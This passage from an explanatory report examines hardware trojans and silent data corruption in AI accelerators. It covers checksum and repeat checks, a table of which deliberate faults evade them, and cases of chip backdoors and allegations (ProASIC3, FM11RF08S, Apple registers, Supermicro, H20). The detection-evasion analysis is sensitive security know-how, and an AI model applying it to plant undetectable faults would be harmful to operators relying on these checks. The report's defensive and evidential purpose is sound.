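The right-hand side needs far less work, because B**1** is a single column. For example, let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of AB are (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose sums are 41 and 93. B**1** is (11, 15), and multiplying it by A also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changes the 22 to 26, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41, and the check detects the fault. The check would not detect two errors that cancel within a row.

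Real accelerators round their results, so the two sides rarely match exactly. In the 16-bit format common in training, rounding can hide a real error. AEGIS therefore adds up the results before the GPU rounds them from 32 bits to 16, and repeats any suspicious calculation to confirm the error. It checks only a sample of multiplications this way, and all its checks together slowed training by 0.86%. Many operators would find this method hard to copy. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most large multiplications run inside vendors' closed software libraries, which operators can't modify.

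### Which deliberate faults these checks would catch

Nobody appears to have tested these systems against deliberate faults, but the likely results follow from how each attack works. The table assumes that the attacker has put any trojan in every GPU of the same model and has programmed it if it needs programming.

| Deliberate fault | Screening test | Repeat on the same GPU | Repeat on another GPU of the same model | Checksum |
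|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voltage glitch during a multiplication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rowhammer flip in a stored weight | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trojan that replaces weights | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Trojan that changes the final scores when it detects a patch | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Trojan that changes the final scores after a set number of inputs | Only if the test is long enough | Often | Often | No |
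| Adders that wear out early | Yes, once errors begin | Sometimes | Often | Yes |

The checksum misses a trojan like the one in *Evil from Within* because the GPU correctly multiplies the wrong weights. If the trojan replaces B with B′, both sides of the equation use B′ and still agree. An owner could calculate B**1** from the original weights on another machine. Using that value, the check would catch the trojan unless the attacker chose new weights with the same row totals. The trojans in HAMLOCK and *FINN-Tro* change the scores after the last multiplication, so a checksum inside that multiplication can't detect the change.

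SDCHunter works by comparing GPUs, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't resolve cases where they all make the same mistake. They consider this unlikely because natural defects are rare and independent, but a trojan in a foundry's masks would affect every chip made from them. Their fallback is to compare with machines known to be good, which an operator wouldn't have if all its GPUs contained the trojan.

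### Telling sabotage from a defect

Defects are common, so a suspicious detail in a faulty GPU is weaker evidence of a trojan than it may seem. Suppose one GPU in a thousand has a natural defect and one in a million has an active trojan. A faulty GPU is then 1,000 times as likely to have a defect as a trojan. If an investigator finds a clue that is 50 times as likely to appear with a trojan as with a defect, a defect is still 20 times as likely as a trojan.

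Errors that occur only with particular data are weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary faults can depend on data too. Core 59 failed on one power of 1.1 but not on the previous one, and several of ByteDance's GPUs failed only when the numbers were within a certain range. An error that depended on one exact pattern, such as a small patch on a picture, would be more suspicious, especially if covering the patch always made the error disappear.

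The same error on several chips is stronger evidence of tampering than an error on one. If one chip in a thousand is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that three randomly chosen chips are all faulty is one in a billion, even before considering whether their errors match. But a shared error can also come from a mistake in the design or in manufacturing. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processors divided certain numbers wrongly because entries were missing from a lookup table. Software can also be responsible, as when a bug in ByteDance's training program set off the same alarm as a faulty GPU.

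Running the work on another company's chips would help to separate these explanations, though the results would still differ slightly. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that training losses on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs agreed to within 0.3%. That is close enough to expose a serious fault, but a backdoor that changes a few chosen answers could easily go unnoticed.

An error that benefits someone deserves the most attention, but a defect can produce one by chance. The fault in Google's encryption core, for example, might have been useful to an attacker. A classifier that always gives the same wrong answer isn't proof of sabotage either, since a defect can cause the same error repeatedly. One of ByteDance's GPUs produced only three different wrong results when Lei and colleagues repeated a multiplication 920,000 times.

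The pattern of flipped bits may also help distinguish a defect from an attack. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a very large simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits, in which most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Repeated flips of only the highest exponent bit would therefore be unusual for a defect in the arithmetic units, though not for one in memory.

An investigator could also run the chip at a lower clock speed. If the error disappears, a late signal probably caused it, whereas a trojan made of ordinary logic gates should still work at the lower speed. This test would miss a trojan that makes circuits wear out early, because late signals cause its errors too. The faulty GPUs at ByteDance ran at normal clock speeds, so records of abnormal voltage or clock settings could reveal an attack through software.

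Most operators probably don't keep the evidence needed to investigate possible sabotage. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, they usually respond to a faulty machine by removing it and returning to the last saved version of the model, without finding out which calculation was wrong. This makes sense for a defect, because training resumes quickly. To investigate sabotage, they would have to keep the GPU and the exact data that caused the error, and might eventually need to destroy the chip to photograph its circuits.

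## Backdoors found in shipped chips, and backdoors alleged

Researchers have several times found secret ways into chips already on sale, but they have not shown that the makers intended to harm customers. The best-documented cases involve a small FPGA, a contactless card and Apple's phone processors. There is much less evidence for the two most prominent accusations about data-centre hardware, which concern Supermicro's servers and NVIDIA's H20 GPU.

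### A secret key in a military FPGA

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold for military and industrial equipment. Customers configure it with their own circuit designs, which Actel said nobody could read back because the chip had no circuit for doing so. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) showed that the chip did have such a circuit, unlocked by a secret key.

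The researchers accessed the chip through its test port, which engineers use to check chips and load designs. They found some of the port's commands in files from Actel's design software, then tried other possible commands and recorded the chip's power use to work out what each one did. One undocumented command required a 128-bit key.

Nobody can guess a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but a chip's power use may change slightly when part of a guess is right. This chip hid the change well. With an ordinary oscilloscope, the researchers estimated that at least 32 consecutive bits had to be right before they could see any difference, and each measurement took about 15 seconds:

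2³² × 15 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

Their own sensor could detect much smaller changes, and found the key in about a day.

The key let them read the customer's design and rewrite protected memory. Every ProASIC3 and three related chip families used the same key. Because the function is built into the silicon, no update can remove it. An attacker could also use it to add a trojan like the one in *Evil from Within*, but would first need a connection to the test port.

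New Electronics reports that Microsemi denied designing any feature that could bypass a customer's security. The company said it disabled the internal test mode in all shipped chips, and that only someone with the customer's passcode could enter it. Schneier (2012) quotes the researchers' reply in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. They said the passcode protected the function only if the customer set a special fuse, which Microsemi hadn't told customers about, and that they could extract the passcode too. According to Computerwoche, Microsemi said it couldn't confirm the attack without the researchers' equipment. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the company later confirmed the function was a factory test interface.

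Skorobogatov and Woods concluded that the backdoor was deliberate, partly because they found traces of it in Actel's design software. These traces are good evidence that someone designed the function deliberately, but it may have been intended for testing. A researcher quoted by Schneier thought that Actel probably regarded it as a debugging feature, and that it might have come with a test circuit bought from another company. The researcher also thought the manufacturer was unlikely to have added it, because adding such a complex function to a finished design is very hard.

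Many reports nevertheless blamed China. In an earlier letter to interested government parties, the researchers had said the chip was made there, but Skorobogatov says they never accused Chinese manufacturers of adding the backdoor. The researchers also had an interest in the story, because they had asked for more funding to develop the patented scanning technique, which Woods's company owned.

### One key for every card

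The FM11RF08S is a contactless card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. It is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an older, widely used design from the Dutch company NXP. The card's owner can set two keys for each of its 16 memory sectors. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, describes sending the card unexpected commands and finding one that accepted a key other than these 32.

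The card's keys are 48 bits long, and the card leaks a little information when it encrypts a random number. Data from one sector left about 537 million possible keys (8,192 × 65,536). Of these, 384 also fitted the data from a second sector and 241 fitted the data from a third, but only one key fitted all three. The calculation took two minutes, and the key worked on every FM11RF08S that Teuwen could test.

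Anyone with this key and a few minutes' access to a card can read its data, even if the owner's settings forbid it, and then work out the owner's keys. Recovering 32 different random keys took about 17 minutes. Teuwen found no way to use the secret key to change the data. Quarkslab (2024), the security company that published the research, reports finding Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

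Neither the paper nor Quarkslab's summary records a reply from Fudan. The chip's history also makes the company's intentions hard to judge. Fudan's older cards have a similar function with a different key. That key also works on some NXP cards from 1998 to 2001 and on a card from the German company Infineon. Fudan may have copied the function along with the rest of an older design.

But copying doesn't explain the new key in the 2020 chip. Someone chose that key, so Fudan's engineers presumably knew about the function and decided to keep it. They may have wanted it for factory tests or for examining faulty cards. The risk to the owner is the same whatever the reason, because anyone who knows the key can use the function.

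### The unknown registers in Apple's chips

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected iPhones, including some belonging to Kaspersky employees. Each attack began with a malicious message that the victim didn't need to open. The attackers then exploited software flaws and finally bypassed a hardware protection for the operating system's most sensitive memory, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*.

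The attackers bypassed the protection through hardware registers, small storage locations that control parts of a chip. Apple's firmware lists the memory addresses that control each device, but Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reports that most of the addresses the attackers used weren't on the list. The attackers wrote three things to the registers: some data, its destination address, and a short code calculated from the data. The hardware then stored the data at that address without the usual protection. This function was present in Apple's A12 to A16 phone chips.

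Kaspersky's best guess was that Apple or the factory had used the function for debugging or testing, or had left it in by mistake (quoted in Security Affairs, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). Apple blocked access to the addresses with a software update, according to CISO2CISO. In June 2023 Russia's security service had accused Apple of helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) spy on iPhones. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in its products.

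Unlike the other two cases, this one involves documented attacks on real victims. Kaspersky said it did not know how the attackers learned to use a function that Apple's firmware never used. They could have learned from an insider or a leaked document, but outsiders can also discover such functions, as the work on the ProASIC3 and the FM11RF08S shows. The attackers' knowledge is therefore weak evidence that Apple helped them.

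The word "backdoor" can overstate what researchers have found. In 2025 the security company Tarlogic called undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip, a "backdoor", then withdrew the term. According to Espressif (2025), the chip's maker, some news reports kept the original wording.

The functions in the ProASIC3, the FM11RF08S and Apple's chips are graded *shown on other hardware* because none of these chips is an AI accelerator. Any claim that their makers meant to harm customers is graded only *alleged*. Data-centre GPUs also need test functions, so they could have a similar weakness, but no published work appears to have found one.

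### Network equipment that the NSA intercepted

Equipment can also leave the factory without a backdoor and acquire one on its way to the customer. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010 that describes this practice. The agency's staff and partners intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment, took them to a secret location and installed devices or software that could later contact the agency. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph published with the document shows people opening a box with a Cisco label.

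The document came from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It is the agency's own account of its work, which makes it much stronger evidence than an outside accusation. It doesn't show that the manufacturers helped, and Cisco complained to President Obama about the practice.

Interception is useful to a spy agency because it affects only the chosen customer. A buyer who inspected a random sample of the same product would almost certainly find nothing. The 2010 document concerns network equipment, but AI servers also pass through distributors and shipping companies. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to detect diversion to China. Some trackers were reportedly inside the servers, but location trackers don't interfere with a server's calculations.

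### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted spy chips the size of a grain of rice on motherboards made for Supermicro, a US server company. The chips reportedly connected to the baseboard management controller and gave the attackers a way into the machine. According to AppleInsider, Bloomberg named Apple and Amazon among more than 30 affected companies. Supermicro's share price fell 41% in a day, from $21.40 to $12.60.

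Apple and Amazon denied the report in unusual detail. Apple said it had investigated thoroughly, and Amazon said it had found no modified hardware. Cluley points out in *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ supported the denials. Supermicro said no customer or government agency had ever told it of malicious hardware in its products.

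Bloomberg stood by its story. It said its reporters had conducted more than 100 interviews and that 17 people, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks" (quoted in NBC News' *Supermicro says investigation found no evidence of 'malicious hardware' reported by Bloomberg*). Bloomberg didn't specify in this statement how many of the 17 had seen an altered board. Most were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they had separate knowledge or had heard the same account.

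Bloomberg did name Joe FitzPatrick, an expert who later reviewed Eclypsium's attack for CNN. He told the podcast *Risky Business* that he had explained to the reporter how such an implant could work in theory, and that he was uneasy when the article described something very similar as fact.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*, Bloomberg reported a few days after the first article that a security expert had found another altered Supermicro server at a US telecommunications company. Bloomberg didn't name the company. The expert, Yossi Appleboum, said the implant was in the network connector. His own company sold products for finding malicious hardware.

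Supermicro then hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co. to examine its motherboards. The sample included current boards, boards of the type described in the article, and boards sold to Apple and Amazon. Nardello found no malicious hardware. Supermicro didn't publish the report, though it offered some details to customers, according to Fortune (2018). Bloomberg declined to comment on the audit.

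The audit is good evidence against a change to every board of those types, but much weaker evidence against a change to a few. Engadget (2018) pointed out that someone could have altered individual boards instead of whole batches. If one board in 1,000 contained an implant and the auditors picked 50 at random, their chance of including at least one would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second long article, *The Long Hack*, with more sources, including named former officials. Its three main claims were that in 2010 the Pentagon found malicious code in its servers' startup chips, that in 2014 Intel traced an intrusion to a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site, and that the FBI later warned several companies about extra chips on motherboards. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations. Only the last claim clearly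 involved added hardware, so confirming the other two would not confirm the central claim of Bloomberg's 2018 article.

Neither article led to a published examination of an altered board. The working interposers in TEE.fail and similar attacks show that a small added device can compromise a server, but not that anyone planted one on Supermicro's boards.

### What China said about the H20

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA designed for China, with reduced performance to comply with US export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it, and in July NVIDIA said sales would resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over "backdoor security risks" in the chip.

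The regulator gave two reasons for summoning NVIDIA, according to a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide documents. It didn't claim to have found a backdoor itself or name any circuit or firmware that might contain one.

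An account linked to Chinese state television said hardware backdoors could allow someone to turn the H20 off remotely and advised Chinese buyers to avoid the chip, according to *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, an article on the Vietnamese technology site dientuungdung.vn. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding remote off-switches, saying hackers could find and use them.

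An H20 has no internet connection of its own, so a command to turn it off remotely would probably have to come through the server's software or network. A Chinese laboratory could record all the traffic to and from an H20 server, or run the server without an internet connection. These tests might miss a dormant function, but a captured command or an unexplained message would be evidence that others could check. No such evidence appears to have been published.

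### How a location check would work

The proposal that the regulator mentioned became the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. Bill Foster, a supporter of the act, said many chips, including NVIDIA's, already had the technology needed to support a location check, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*. His claim doesn't mean that NVIDIA was secretly tracking its customers.

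A chip doesn't need a satellite receiver to prove roughly where it is. In one common proposal, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

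A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore and someone has smuggled the chip to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the reply must take at least 30 milliseconds, or 45 through optical fibre, where light is slower. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

This would defeat the TEE.fail trick of forwarding a request to a GPU elsewhere, because forwarding takes time. But it wouldn't stop an owner who had copied the chip's private key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Beijing. Location checks therefore depend on protecting the key from physical attacks by the chip's owner.

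Whether such a function counts as a backdoor depends partly on what it can do and whether the owner knows about it. A hidden command that stops the chip would give someone else control over it, while a public check that only reports an approximate location would not. Even a public check could worry a Chinese buyer, since it would serve the interests of the US government.

### From the summons to December 2026

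The proposed Chip Security Act would allow periodic inspections at the customer's site instead of requiring every chip to report its location, according to the version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The US Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to require one. Rehman objects that predictable inspections would give smugglers time to move chips.

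The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, NVIDIA can build a location check, but that isn't evidence that the H20 contains a hidden one.

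In October the security company Lava showed that chips can be detected without a backdoor. It found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, which US rules bar from China, on the network of state-owned China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that Lava used NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring software, which operators sometimes leave open to the internet without a password. Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were. NVIDIA had confirmed that it was developing a tool to locate its chips, but hadn't released it.

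The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that some buyers in China with military links still asked for NVIDIA's products despite China's objections. This is only weak evidence that those buyers disbelieved the warning, because they may have had no good alternative or planned to use the chips offline.

In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). By late 2026, NVIDIA had stopped selling the chip there. Security concerns may have contributed to Beijing's caution, as may its wish to support Chinese chipmakers.

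By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the bill. China had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

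### The same questions for both allegations

The table asks the same questions about both allegations. It includes the FM11RF08S to show what a well-documented case looks like.

| Question | Supermicro | H20 | FM11RF08S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specimen? | No altered board that outsiders can examine | The chip is available, but nobody has identified a backdoor in it | Yes, the cards are on general sale |
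| Has anyone described a mechanism? | In outline: an extra chip connected to the management controller | No, only supposed abilities | Yes, in full |
| Has anyone independently replicated the finding? | No | No | Partly: other people ran tests on further cards, and the tools are public |
| Who has an interest? | Bloomberg, Supermicro, its customers and both governments | China's regulator and chipmakers, NVIDIA and US lawmakers | Quarkslab, which sells security audits, and Fudan |

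Both allegations have the grade *alleged*. Those who make them and the companies that deny them all have interests at stake. These interests don't make a claim false, but they do mean that a statement from either side can't replace a specimen or a test.

The lack of a specimen counts more against Bloomberg's account than it would against a claim about a trojan inside a chip, because an extra component on a motherboard is much easier to find than a few altered transistors. The reports also gave many owners of Supermicro servers a reason to look. But if agents altered only a few boards, the victims or a government might have removed them all and kept the findings secret.

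The regulator could have produced better evidence for its accusation about the H20. The chips are in Chinese data centres, and it could have asked several laboratories to test them. Without NVIDIA's design files, the laboratories would have struggled to rule out a hidden circuit, but they would have needed to demonstrate only one unexplained command or transmission to support the accusation.

### A search for confirmed attacks on accelerators

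A search of research papers, vendors' security notices and news reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed hardware trojan in an AI accelerator that a customer was using. It also found no confirmed case of someone deliberately heating such an accelerator to cause errors. The search couldn't cover classified findings or companies' private records, and it covered few sources in Chinese.

How much this reduces the chance that a trojan exists depends on how likely anyone was to find and report one. If p is the chance before the search and d is the chance that a real trojan would have become public, the chance after an unsuccessful search is:

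p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

If p is 1% and a trojan had a 95% chance of becoming public, the unsuccessful search lowers the 1% to about 0.05%. With only a 5% chance of becoming public, it falls to 0.95%. The 5% figure is probably closer to the truth for a well-hidden trojan, because finished accelerators are so hard to inspect.

Deliberate heating should leave more traces, because it requires access to the machine and would normally show up in temperature logs. But an operator who saw a GPU overheat would probably suspect the cooling system and replace the part.
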